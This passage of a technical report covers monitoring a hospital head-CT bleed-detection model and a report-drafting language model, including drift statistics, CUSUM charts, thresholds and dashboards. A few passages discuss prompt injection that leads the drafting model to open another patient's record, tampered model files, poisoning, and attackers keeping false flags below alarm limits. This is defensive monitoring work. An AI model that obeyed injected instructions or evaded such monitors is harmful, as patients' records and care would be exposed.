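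The American rules may not help with the report-drafting model. If the hospital builds it from a general-purpose language model and its own software, there may be no manufacturer that has applied to the FDA. The hospital would then have to write the component list and the patching plan itself.

### Why a lower count may not mean less risk

A sceptic could reasonably object that these numbers count openings, whereas patients care about harm. A server with ten well-defended interfaces may be safer than one with two careless ones. Managers who want a better number can also get one without protecting anybody:

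| Measure | A way to improve it without making patients safer | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed interfaces | Send three connections through one gateway that accepts the same traffic | What each interface accepts |
| Privileged accounts | Replace ten named accounts with one shared password | Accounts that belong to no single person |
| Known exploited vulnerabilities | Leave components off the list | Date and completeness of the SBOM |
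| Time to patch | Count only finished patches | Age of the oldest unpatched flaw |
| Traffic logged | Store logs that nobody reads | Time until staff notice a test event |

The shared password makes things worse, because staff can no longer tell from the log who did what. The average patching time can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the hospital patches nine minor flaws in five days each but leaves a tenth, which attackers are already exploiting, open for 200 days. Until the tenth is patched, the average is five days, because it counts only finished patches. When staff fix the tenth flaw, the average rises to about 25 days, even though the system is now safer.

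Counts do not measure risk, as the objection holds, but they do describe something staff can verify. A true risk figure would need the probability of an attack, which nobody knows, so a hospital would have to invent the figure's most important input. The FDA guidance states that the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident cannot be quantified from historical data or modelling, and recommends assessing how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness instead.

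Some reductions in attack surface also improve security however likely an attack is. Removing an interface stops every attack that depends on it, including those that use undiscovered flaws, whereas routing the same traffic through a gateway may stop none. Staff can check whether a change helps by trying the same attack before and after it. For the report-drafting model, they could add a harmless instruction to a dummy letter that tells the software to open a second dummy patient's record. If the attempt succeeded before the restriction and the record system now blocks it, the lower score reflects a real improvement.

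This reply does not justify using the counts to rank hospitals or predict attacks. Howard and colleagues expected a more exposed system to be more likely to be attacked, but they presented this as an intuition, and hospitals have too few confirmed cases to test it.

Closing an entry point can also harm patients. If the head-CT hospital ended the vendor's remote access, a fault that an engineer now fixes in an hour might take a day to fix, and about five bleeds would go unflagged during that day. The hospital might do better to keep the connection closed by default, have a named staff member open it for each repair, and log everything the engineer does.

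## Setting thresholds for action

A measurement leads to action only if someone has decided in advance which values are too high or too low. Hospitals can base that threshold on a convention, a clinical margin, variation in the baseline, or how serious missed alarms are compared with false ones.

| Basis | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Investigate when the PSI exceeds 0.1 | Ignores the number of cases and the harm to patients |
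| Clinical margin | Act when sensitivity is below 80% | Needs many confirmed diagnoses |
| Control limits | Investigate when the daily number of flags leaves its usual range | The usual range may itself be unacceptable |
| Cost of errors | Choose the limit with the lowest expected cost | Some of the costs are guesses |

The last three work best in combination. Convention is the easiest to apply and the hardest to defend.

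### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Under a widely quoted rule for the population stability index (PSI), a value below 0.10 needs no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 text on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Banks use them to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones they used to build a scorecard. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that users apply the thresholds without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

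False alarms and missed changes both depend on the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a variable with ten equal bands. When nothing had changed, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases. These false alarms are a real problem for hospitals, which often have small samples. With 500 cases, the PSI almost never reached 0.25, even after a moderate change. This result is less serious than it looks, because the simulated change had a true PSI of only 0.1.

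With large samples, a PSI threshold of 0.1 rarely raises false alarms but can miss substantial changes. For samples of 1,000 cases or more, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, ran a million simulations at each size, and the PSI never reached 0.1 by chance. But if one band shrinks from 10% of cases to 5% and another grows from 10% to 15%, the PSI is only 0.055 at any sample size.

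The choice of bands can matter even more. In another of their examples, ten bands each holding 10% of the data shift to holding 5% and 15% alternately, which gives a PSI of 0.275. Merging neighbouring pairs to make five bands reduces the PSI to exactly zero.

The PSI, like the KS test, can miss a small group of patients on whom the model may fail. If children rose from 0.5% to 2% of head-CT patients, the PSI for a simple split between children and adults would be only 0.02.

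A hospital can calculate a limit on the population stability index (PSI) for its own sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes how to do this by drawing many random samples from the baseline proportions, calculating the PSI of each, and taking the value that only 5% exceed. With ten equal bands, the limit is roughly 0.18 for a day of 100 scans and 0.006 for a month of 3,000. A PSI above the limit is hard to attribute to chance, but the change may still be too small to matter.

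### A clinical margin

A clinical margin is based on how much deterioration clinicians would accept. The head-CT hospital sees about 180 bleeds a month, so each percentage point of sensitivity lost means about 1.8 more missed bleeds a month. If its radiologists would accept no more than 36 missed bleeds a month, the minimum sensitivity is 80%.

Dolin and colleagues describe two tests based on such margins. One asks whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount since deployment, and the other whether it is below a fixed minimum:

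$$H_0: M_{t_1} \geq \tau_{\text{spec}} \qquad H_1: M_{t_1} < \tau_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $M_{t_1}$ is current performance and $\tau_{\text{spec}}$ is the minimum. The test treats the model as acceptable ($H_0$) until the data show otherwise ($H_1$). With 180 bleeds and a 5% risk of error, the hospital could conclude that sensitivity was below 80% only after 46 misses. A model whose sensitivity had fallen to 75% would reach that number in just under half of months.

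A result that is not significant cannot demonstrate sustained performance, because it may only mean that there were too few cases, although Dolin and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind can. To demonstrate acceptable performance, the hospital has to assume that sensitivity is 80% or lower until the data show otherwise. It could then be confident that sensitivity was above 80% only in months with 26 misses or fewer.

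| Missed bleeds among 180 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | Sensitivity is above 80% |
| 27 to 45 | The data do not settle the question |
| 46 or more | Sensitivity is below 80% |

An unchanged model, which misses about 18 bleeds a month, would stay in the top row in about 98% of months. The two boundaries therefore make good warning and action thresholds. Waiting for proof of failure before investigating would expose patients to the risk that the model is failing but there is too little data to prove it.

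Margins can apply to input data as well. Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the PSI with a statistic that tests whether any band has changed by more than a tolerable amount:

$$\text{PRS} = \sum_j \frac{(\hat p_j - p_{0j})^2}{p_{0j}}$$

where $p_{0j}$ is the baseline share in band $j$ and $\hat p_j$ is the current share. In the earlier age example, the shares of patients under 40 and over 80 each moved by ten points, which gives a value of 0.117. If the hospital tolerates changes of up to five points, the limit is about 0.16 for one day of scans and 0.075 for a week. One day's data would therefore be too little to show an intolerable change, but a week's would be enough.

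### Control limits from the baseline

Confirmed diagnoses arrive late, so a hospital also needs thresholds for early signals such as the flag rate. These signals have no clinical margin, but the baseline shows how much they normally vary. Feng and colleagues (2022) borrow two terms from industrial quality control: common-cause variation, which is the unavoidable variability of a system that works as intended, and special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. Control limits mark the range that common causes usually produce.

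A traditional choice is three standard deviations on either side of the average. With 100 scans a day and a flag rate of 10%, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9}=3$$

so the limits are 1 and 19 flags. Chance alone would produce 20 or more flags less than once a year. The limits need to widen on busier days, and if the real daily counts vary more than this formula predicts, the hospital should use the variation it has observed. Feng and colleagues suggest removing predictable patterns such as seasonality first, by modelling the expected value and charting the difference from it.

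Control limits show only whether a process is behaving as usual, so they don't flag any fault already present in the baseline. An erratic baseline also gives wide limits, so the least reliable models would trigger the fewest alarms.

### A CUSUM on the flag rate

A daily limit treats each day separately, so it reacts slowly to a modest, persistent rise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up evidence from case to case. Hospitals often use such charts to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*.

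The analyst first chooses a change worth detecting, here a doubling of the odds of a flag. The baseline odds are 1 to 9, or 10%. Doubled, they are 2 to 9, or 18.2%. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the weights:

$$W_{\text{flagged}}=\ln\frac{0.182}{0.10}=0.598 \qquad W_{\text{unflagged}}=\ln\frac{0.818}{0.90}=-0.095$$

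Each flagged scan adds 0.598 to a running total and each unflagged scan subtracts 0.095. The total never goes below zero:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+W_t)$$

The floor keeps the total from falling so low during a long quiet period that it would hide a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit $h$. Twelve flags among 40 scans, where only about four would be normal, would be enough to reach a limit of 4.5.

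If the flag rate has not changed, the total falls by an average of 0.0260 per scan, apart from the effect of the floor. If the odds have doubled, it rises by 0.0307. Wald's approximation then gives the average number of scans between false alarms (the false-alarm interval) and the average number needed to detect the change:

$$\text{false-alarm interval}\approx\frac{e^h-h-1}{0.0260} \qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{h+e^{-h}-1}{0.0307}$$

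With a limit of 4.5, the head-CT hospital would have a false alarm about every 3,250 scans, or about once a month, and would detect a doubling of the odds after about 115 scans, or little more than a day. Both intervals are actually somewhat longer, because the approximation ignores how far the last step goes past the limit.

One false alarm a month sounds acceptable, but few hospitals run a single chart. Separate charts for each scanner, age group and direction of change soon add up to 40. If each covers 100 cases a day, they produce 40 × 100 / 3,250 ≈ 1.2 false alarms a day. Raising the limit solves most of this problem at a surprisingly low price:

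| Limit | Scans between false alarms, one chart | Scans to detect doubled odds | False alarms from 40 charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 620 | 67 | 6.5 a day |
| 4.5 | 3,250 | 115 | 1.2 a day |
| 6.0 | 15,000 | 163 | One every 4 days |
| 8.1 | 126,000 | 231 | One a month |

Raising the limit from 4.5 to 8.1 makes false alarms almost 40 times rarer and adds just over a day to the detection delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) proves both relationships for CUSUM charts in general.

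A CUSUM's advantage over a daily limit is greatest for moderate changes. For example, if the model's specificity falls from 95% to 90%, the flag rate rises to 14.8%. A daily limit of 20 flags would take ten or eleven days on average to detect the rise, while a CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval would take about five.

Neither method would reliably reveal a fall in sensitivity, since that hardly affects the number of flags. The hospital needs a second chart that tracks only confirmed bleeds. The model normally misses 10% of them, so the same weights apply, with 0.598 for a missed bleed and −0.095 for a detected one. At a limit of 4.5, a false alarm would occur about every 18 months. If sensitivity fell to 75%, the chart would raise an alarm after about 52 bleeds, or nine days once the radiologists' reports are available.

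### Risk adjustment and simulated limits

An influx of sicker patients can raise the flag rate without any change in the model. A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each output with what would be normal for that patient. If $p$ is the expected probability of a flag and the chart looks for doubled odds, the weights that Hubig and colleagues give, which come from work by Steiner and colleagues, become

$$W_{\text{flagged}}=\ln\frac{2}{1+p} \qquad W_{\text{unflagged}}=-\ln(1+p)$$

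| Patient | Expected chance of a flag | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, mild headache | 3% | +0.664 | −0.030 |
| Average | 10% | +0.598 | −0.095 |
| Over 80, serious fall | 25% | +0.470 | −0.223 |

A flag adds more to the adjusted total if it was unlikely. If the hospital began scanning only patients from the bottom row, an unadjusted chart would raise an alarm within about 50 scans, while the adjusted total would tend to fall.

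A separate model supplies the expected probability. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* estimates a patient's risk of death from the Parsonnet score, which rates risk before heart surgery. The predicted risk is about 2.5% for a score of 0 and 20% for a score of 30. The adjustment is only as accurate as this model. In the FAMOS study, Luis and colleagues adjusted for age and sex alone, so a change in how ill the patients were could still have caused an alarm. Adjusting for too many variables is also risky. If the variables included the scanner's make, and the baseline already included a scanner that produced too many false flags, the expected probability for that scanner would include those false flags.

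Wald's formula does not fit a chart whose weights vary from patient to patient, so analysts find the limit by simulation. Hubig and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Simulate many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed, each as long as the planned monitoring period.
2. Calculate the CUSUM for each sequence without any limit.
3. Record the highest value that each CUSUM reaches.
4. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, choose the value that only 5% of those maximums exceed.

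They prefer this to choosing an average interval because the time to a false alarm varies so widely. With an average interval of 3,250 scans, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month of 3,000 scans is about 60%, and half of all false alarms come within about 2,250 scans of the last reset. But the 5% applies only to the simulated period, and the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

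Simulation also shows when there is too little data to monitor. The three researchers tested limits for German hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 patients a year per quality measure. Most charts had little power, and at the smallest hospitals most raised no alarm within a year even when care had worsened. In one group of low-risk patients, the simulated limit for the smallest hospitals was zero, so the chart raised an alarm for every patient. A hospital with so few cases would have to pool data or review each failure individually.

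### Weighing false alarms against delay

No formula shows how many false alarms are worth accepting for faster detection, but a rough cost estimate can help. Suppose investigating a false alarm takes three hours of staff time, a real failure happens once a year, and clinicians judge each day of undetected failure to be as bad as losing 100 hours of staff time. For a single chart of the flag rate, the expected yearly cost is then:

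| Limit | Investigating false alarms | Delay in detecting the failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 177 hours | 67 hours | 244 hours |
| 4.5 | 34 hours | 114 hours | 148 hours |
| 6.0 | 7 hours | 163 hours | 170 hours |

A limit of about 4.6 gives the lowest total, and any limit between 4 and 5.5 raises it by at most about 7%. If a day of undetected failure were only as bad as losing ten hours, the best limit would be about 6.8. A tenfold change in the most uncertain assumption moves the best limit by little more than two points. This answers part of the objection that nobody can quantify harm to patients, because a very rough judgement is enough.

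Staff may also start to ignore alarms if most of them are false, which the table doesn't take into account. Many hospitals may therefore find it easier to start with the number of false alarms that staff can handle. Feng and colleagues similarly describe well-designed charts as keeping false alarms below a set rate while minimising the delay. If an analyst can investigate two false alarms a month from 40 charts, each chart needs a false-alarm interval of about 60,000 scans. That requires a limit of about 7.4, at which a chart takes roughly two days to detect a doubling of the odds. If clinicians consider two days too long for one of the charts, the hospital can lower the limit on that chart and raise it slightly on the others.

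### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff use it once. A hospital that tests a fresh week of data every week will have at least one false alarm in 93% of years, since 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93. Retesting a growing set of data causes the same problem more slowly. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising as long as testing continues. A p-value is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but when a hospital tests until something looks wrong, the sample size depends on the results.

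Sequential tests remain valid however often staff look. Many of them use e-values, which are easiest to understand as the winnings from a fair bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the odds of a flag have doubled. Each flagged scan multiplies the money by 1.818 and each unflagged scan by 0.909. If the flag rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

$$0.10\times1.818+0.90\times0.909=1$$

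so the gambler should expect to gain nothing. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if somebody checks after every scan for years. Reaching $20 therefore justifies an alarm at the 5% level.

The CUSUM weights, 0.598 and −0.095, are the logarithms of these multipliers. The two methods differ only in that the CUSUM has a floor. Without a floor, the bet permanently caps the chance of a false alarm, but it can be very slow to detect a change. After 1,000 scans with no change, the gambler has typically lost so much that a doubling of the odds would take about 950 more scans to detect, compared with about 115 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM in effect starts a new bet whenever the old one falls below $1, which makes it fast but also means it will eventually raise a false alarm. For continuous monitoring, a CUSUM with a known false-alarm interval is usually more useful.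 An e-value suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether last night's software update changed the flag rate.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an estimate. It gives a range at every point in time, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% margin of error holds for only one planned check. This makes the ranges wider. After a month with 180 bleeds, one common method would give a margin of about 7 percentage points for sensitivity, instead of 4. But staff could check the figure every morning and act as soon as the whole range fell below 80%.

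E-values also help when there are multiple charts. Dolin and colleagues mention the e-BH procedure, which controls the expected share of alarms that are false. With 40 charts and a target of 10%, a chart needs an e-value of at least 400 to raise an alarm on its own. If four charts reach 100, they all raise alarms, because several strong signals together are more convincing. The guarantee holds even if the charts are related, as they would be if the same patients appeared in the charts for age, scanner and time of day.

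### The case for making valid tests standard

Dolin and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that tests with known error rates should be a standard part of monitoring clinical AI. They describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A test with a stated margin and error rate lets a regulator or another hospital repeat the analysis and reach the same conclusion. It also stops a manufacturer from deciding after the fact that a decline was too small to count.

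A model that keeps learning could adapt to drift by itself, but it needs a steady supply of correct diagnoses and leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred, but it requires prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which track how unusual new cases are, assume that the order of cases carries no information, and they often react only after performance has fallen.

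The principle is sound, but the recommended tests have some of the same problems. The first is that confirmed diagnoses accumulate slowly. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the head-CT hospital would need about 340 confirmed bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting that it was below 85%. Collecting them would take nearly two months, or about a year and a half for a group of patients with a tenth of the bleeds. The second problem is that tests on data with many dimensions, such as images, need more cases to detect the same change.

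A third difficulty is that the tests assume cases within each period are independent, but hospital cases often come in clusters. Suppose every head-CT patient had two scans and the model always gave both the same result. A CUSUM that counted them as separate evidence would have a false alarm about every 480 scans instead of every 3,250. Counting only each patient's first scan would largely solve that problem, but a flu season or a change of night-shift staff can also link cases, and those links are harder to remove.

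The paper's main tests also compare two fixed samples, so a hospital that repeated them every week would no longer get the stated error rate unless it added one of the sequential methods, which the paper mentions only briefly. The proposal doesn't cover generative models, so it offers no ready-made test for note-drafting software. Even so, these difficulties are mostly reasons to state a test's limits openly. An informal review of the same 30 cases uses no more information than a formal test, and its error rate is unknown.

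### Warning and action thresholds

With a single threshold, staff must choose between reacting too often and reacting too late. Most schemes therefore have a warning threshold, which triggers an investigation, and an action threshold for more serious deterioration, which triggers a mandatory intervention. The gap between them should depend on how long a remedy takes. If sensitivity is falling by one percentage point a month and the vendor needs three months to supply a new version, a hospital that requires at least 80% sensitivity needs a warning threshold of at least 83%, plus a margin for measurement error.

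Rotalinti and colleagues, the MHRA's expert group, propose four criteria for judging how serious a drift is:

- Velocity is the speed and direction of the change. The group describes a drift over 5 to 10 years as gradual and one over days or weeks as abrupt. An unexpected improvement also needs an explanation.
- Magnitude is its size, for which there is no universal unit. It could be a fall in AUROC, a calibration error or the number of patients whose care would change.
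- Cause is the most plausible explanation, which clinical and technical experts should work out together.
- Impact is the potential harm to patients, together with the consequences for legal compliance, data protection, fairness and daily operations.

Two invented cases at the head-CT hospital show how the criteria lead to different responses:

| | Odds of a flag double overnight | Sensitivity in patients over 75 falls by a point a year |
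|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Abrupt | Gradual |
| Magnitude | Eight extra flags a day | About nine more missed bleeds each year |
| Cause | Probably that night's scanner update | Unknown |
| Impact | Wasted reading time, real bleeds wait longer | Later diagnosis, concentrated in one age group |
| Response | Intervene the same day | Audit, then a planned correction |

The second case is slower and would trigger fewer alarms, but it may harm more patients if nobody looks at the age group separately.

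The same amount of change can warrant action in one use of a model but not in another. The group reasons that more false positives may be acceptable in a screening system if their consequences are mainly operational. Diagnostic and triage systems may need much lower thresholds, because even a small rise in missed cases can endanger patients. The group gives no numbers, which is reasonable for guidance that covers every kind of device, but hospitals are left to choose them, which is the hardest part. It recommends revising thresholds as the consequences of a drift become clearer. A hospital that does so should record the reason and the date, since otherwise staff could raise a threshold whenever the model crossed it.

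When a metric crosses an action threshold, the automatic response should be a step that staff can reverse, such as hiding the flags or returning to the previous version. A model update should wait until the cause is known. The group instead expects a sudden, large drift, such as one caused by a new policy or guideline, to trigger an update whatever the root cause. That would be the wrong response to a broken data feed.

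### When one event is enough

Statistical thresholds suit measurements that vary by chance, but some security checks hardly vary. The signature on a model file should match every time, so a single failure justifies refusing to load the file. Refusing causes little disruption if the server can keep running the last verified version, whereas loading an altered model could affect every patient.

Averaging such events would be a mistake, because if a hospital reported "99.9% of signatures valid", the other 0.1% might be the one file that an attacker had replaced. An attacker can also stay within statistical limits. The total on the flag-rate chart tends to rise only if more than about 13.7% of scans are flagged, so an attacker could add three false flags a day and rarely cause an alarm.

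The threshold should depend on how often each event occurs when nobody is attacking. The figures below use the earlier assumptions of one signature failure per 1,000 untouched scans and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate:

| Event | Expected number without an attack | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file fails its signature check | None | 1 | Refuse to load the file |
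| Query matches no order or planned test | None | 1 | Suspend the account and ask its owner |
| Language model tries to open another patient's record | Almost none | 1 | Block the request and keep the prompt |
| Scan fails its signature check | One every 10 days | 1 for that scan, 3 in a day for the system | Compare with the scanner's copy |
| Detector marks a scan as altered | One a day | 5 in a day | Check what the marked scans share |

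Three failed scan signatures in a day would occur by chance less than once in 17 years if the failures were independent. Staff should first check for a shared cause, such as image compression. The last row needs a count because a mark on its own is nearly always false.

With a threshold of one, staff must explain every event, which is practical only while false alarms are very rare. If harmless software causes a signature check to fail every week, the hospital should fix that software and leave the threshold at one. If the hospital accepted a few failures a week as normal, an attacker could cause that many without prompting an investigation.

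## Presenting the metrics on a dashboard

A threshold protects patients only if somebody learns that the model has crossed it and can act. A dashboard is a page of figures and charts that staff consult for this purpose. Its contents should depend on the decisions its readers make.

| Who decides | Decision | What they need to see | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Whether to rely on the flag for this scan | One status message in the reading list | With every scan |
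| Model's maintainers | Whether something has broken, and where | Feed, inputs, outputs, sentinel cases | Urgent alerts at once, full review twice a week |
| Security team | Whether someone has tampered with the system | Failed signatures, unmatched queries, blocked tool calls | Urgent alerts at once, full review weekly |
| Oversight committee | Whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the model | Accuracy with margins of error, results by patient group, unresolved problems | Quarterly, and whenever a metric crosses an action threshold |

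The radiologist needs the least information. Faust and colleagues used four colour-coded messages for clinicians who relied on Control Tower, the Mayo Clinic's palliative care model. Blue meant normal operation and green meant a minor change to the tool's layout. Yellow meant that there might be problems, such as day-old scores, and that clinicians could use the tool at their discretion. Red meant that they should not use it until the team had fixed a serious fault, such as a missing input variable. The best part of this scheme is that it tells clinicians whether to use the tool. The colours are less convincing, because many people would take green to mean that all is well. A sentence such as "Do not rely on flags: no scans scored since 03:10" is safer than a colour alone.

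The Mayo radiology team that runs 17 imaging algorithms also sends different information to different audiences. Cook and colleagues describe software that emails IT staff when an algorithm fails or uses too much memory. Weekly dashboards go to managers and to people outside the team, such as the person who proposed an algorithm. A steering committee requires a full review of each algorithm every year. Before this system began in 2024, radiologists were often the first to notice that results were missing.

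A committee needs more time between reviews because it takes many cases to estimate accuracy precisely. In a quarter, the head-CT hospital sees about 550 bleeds, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 2.5 percentage points. The committee also needs to know how often the model's flags are correct, which AUROC does not show. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, describes a model that predicted readmission for heart failure. Its AUROC was above the usual standard, but a committee that asked how often its flags were correct learned that most were wrong.

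### What Control Tower's builders learned

Control Tower's monitoring platform took six months to build and has five tabs. The first plots recent risk scores on a linear and a logarithmic scale, because most scores are close to zero and a shift among them would otherwise be hard to see. The other tabs cover the input variables, their history since launch, missing values and the number of daily runs.

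Four people took monthly turns checking the platform every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught weekend problems, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. Each check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong. The model's developer was not on the rota because their main task would be to retrain the model when necessary.

Team members disagreed about which changes mattered. One might dismiss a 5% shift in a variable that another wanted to act on at once, so they discussed shifts by email. Showing the limit and the agreed response beside each chart would settle many of these disagreements in advance.

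The platform also had no accuracy figures. Faust's team had planned to collect data on which patients actually received palliative care, but ran out of time before the model's clinical trial began and then prioritized other work. After two years, the team could tell from the platform that the scores had been fairly stable, but not whether they were accurate. A hospital should therefore arrange how it will collect confirmed diagnoses before it designs charts.

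### How UCSF chose its measures

The University of California, San Francisco, used a more formal process to decide what to monitor. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how staff tried it on software that drafts notes from consultations. They first collected possible measures from published studies. A panel of clinicians, data scientists, researchers and others then rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. For measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility, smaller groups specified the cases to sample, the data sources and the analysis. UCSF provides the measures by email on request.

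The feasibility rule stops a hospital from promising figures it can't produce, but it could also exclude a vital measure. If radiologists at the head-CT hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, the number of missed bleeds might score 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility. The dashboard should list such a measure as "not measured", so the committee knows about the gap and can decide whether to pay for an audit.

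### Control charts or traffic lights

Many hospital dashboards colour each figure red, amber or green according to whether it meets a target. Chance alone can move a figure across the target. Suppose the head-CT hospital aims for no more than 20 missed bleeds a month. An unchanged model that misses 18 on average would still exceed the target in about three months a year. Staff might respond to each red month by changing a procedure that was not at fault, then credit the change when the figure turned green again.

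*From stoplight reports to time series* (2017) gives a real example of this mistake. A hospital's chief executive congratulated an infection control leader when monthly MRSA infections fell from four to two. A couple of months later, the executive demanded to know why they had risen from two to four. If the true average was three a month, chance alone would produce two or fewer infections in 42% of months and four or more in 35%. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, one interviewee complained that a red flag could alarm the board about ordinary variation when the hospital had few resources to spare.

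A control chart plots a metric over time with its average and control limits. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which such charts helped hospital decision-makers avoid overreacting to normal variation. Without the limits, people tend to focus on the latest and most extreme points.

Traffic-light colours have some support. *Electronic audit and feedback intervention with action implementation toolbox*, a 2017 trial protocol for intensive care, cites evidence that colour-coded comparisons help staff set appropriate goals for improvement. The protocol sets its colour thresholds partly to show enough green that staff don't reject the feedback, and enough yellow and red to prompt action. Thresholds chosen this way may motivate people, but they make the colours a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

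Control charts have the opposite weakness. A model that has missed a quarter of bleeds since its first day will stay comfortably within its own limits. A dashboard therefore has to show separately whether a figure has changed and whether it is good enough. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, describe a compact way to do this for English hospital boards. Each measure gets one icon for unusual change and another for performance against its target, so a single page can summarise many control charts. For the head-CT model's sensitivity, the combinations would mean:

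| | Meets the 80% minimum | Below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No unusual change | Leave the model alone | Look for a long-standing fault |
| Unusual worsening | Find the cause before it gets worse | Intervene now |

Training may help hospitals adopt control charts, but the evidence is mixed. Kudrna and colleagues found that control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in board papers at ten hospitals that had received training, and from 0.6% to 1.2% at ten that had not. These hospitals had chosen to take part. In a randomised trial by Schmidtke and colleagues, use rose by 29 percentage points with training and 30 without. The trial included only 15 hospitals, so it could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Both studies counted charts, so neither could show whether boards made better decisions.

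### Details that prevent misreading

A dashboard should show the count beside each percentage. A sensitivity of 67% could mean that the model found two of three bleeds on one night shift, which gives a 95% range of 21% to 94%. Showing "2 of 3" and the range makes it much harder to treat the 67% as a model failure.

Results for patient groups need the same treatment, because with enough groups one will usually look bad. Suppose the hospital displays ten groups, each with 18 bleeds a month. Even if the model's sensitivity is 90% in every group, at least one will appear to have a sensitivity of 72% or less about one month in four. A full year of data for each group, with its range, is more useful than a monthly ranking.

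An average over a long period can hide a recent decline in performance. At Mayo, the monthly share of failed runs for an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck rose through much of 2024, while its running average stayed below 5%. If a model fails on 2% of runs each month for two years and the rate then jumps to 12%, the average since launch is only about 3% three months later. The dashboard should therefore plot each month's value, even if it also shows an average.

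Labels should explain what the limits mean. In the study by Kudrna and colleagues, 56% of the control charts with labelled limits used only abbreviations such as "UCL". A label such as "Chance alone rarely produces more than 19 flags a day" would be clearer. The running total on a CUSUM chart is even harder for radiologists to interpret. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a simpler chart of observed minus expected events, which surgeons can read without statistical training. If the head-CT model has missed 27 bleeds when 18 misses were expected, the line stands at +9. The CUSUM can still run in the background to trigger the alarm.

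Vertical marks on the charts should show software updates, new scanners, changes to the operating point and new reporting guidelines. They help staff find possible causes, but a shift close to a mark may be a coincidence. If 50 marked events a year occur at random times, about 60% of days will fall within three days of one. Staff may want to recalculate the control limits after a known change. If a scanner update has raised the flag rate from 10% to 15%, new limits would make the chart look normal again while radiologists continued to read five extra flags a day. The old average should stay visible until someone has decided that the new level is acceptable.

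### Missing data and lost records

An error count falls to zero when a model makes no errors, but also when it receives no scans. A dashboard should distinguish these cases by turning the panel grey when scans stop arriving and displaying the time of the last data. Showing the number of scans beside the error count also helps, because readers can see from "0 errors in 0 scans" that the model had nothing to process.

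Comparing the model's list of scans with the scanner's works better than raising an alarm after an hour without scans. At the head-CT hospital, such a gap would be unusual during the day, but at one scan an hour overnight, more than a third of hours would have none. The dashboard can also freeze, so a separate server should raise an alarm if the dashboard stops sending a regular signal.

Accuracy panels need a third state for incomplete figures. If radiologists have reported only 60% of last week's scans, the panel should show that percentage and leave that week out of any comparison with the limits.

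FAMOS, the monitoring service that Luis and colleagues tested, has a delay of 20 seconds, so it can reveal a broken feed almost at once. Storage was a bigger problem than speed. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the study lost the second site's input and output data because the researchers tried to extract them after that. They recommend retaining data for longer, extracting them automatically and keeping the results within the hospital's process for managing clinical risk.

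Thirty days of records would be far too little for the head-CT hospital. Sensitivity in a small age group takes about a year to estimate, and a comparison with the same month of the previous year needs at least 13 months of data. Abtahi estimates that poisoning of a radiology model could go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, which is another reason to keep records longer.

Monitoring data need not take up much storage. Faust and colleagues found that daily summary figures took up a trivial amount of space, whereas patient-level data for Control Tower grew by gigabytes a day. The head-CT hospital could leave the images in its archive and keep one row per scan, with the score, flag, model version, scanner, age band and a link to the image, which would add only about 36,500 rows a year. Because the rows concern patients, the hospital needs to set a date for deleting them and have a way to suspend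 deletion during an investigation.

### One page for the head-CT model

The page below follows a scan from the scanner to the radiologist, then covers accuracy and security. The values are invented. Most of the limits come from earlier calculations, and the rest are illustrative.

| Panel | Metric | Value | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Completed scans that the model scored yesterday | 100 of 100 | 1 unscored after 10 minutes | Imaging IT |
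| Images | Anomalous scans yesterday | 1 of 100 | 5 in a day | Data scientist |
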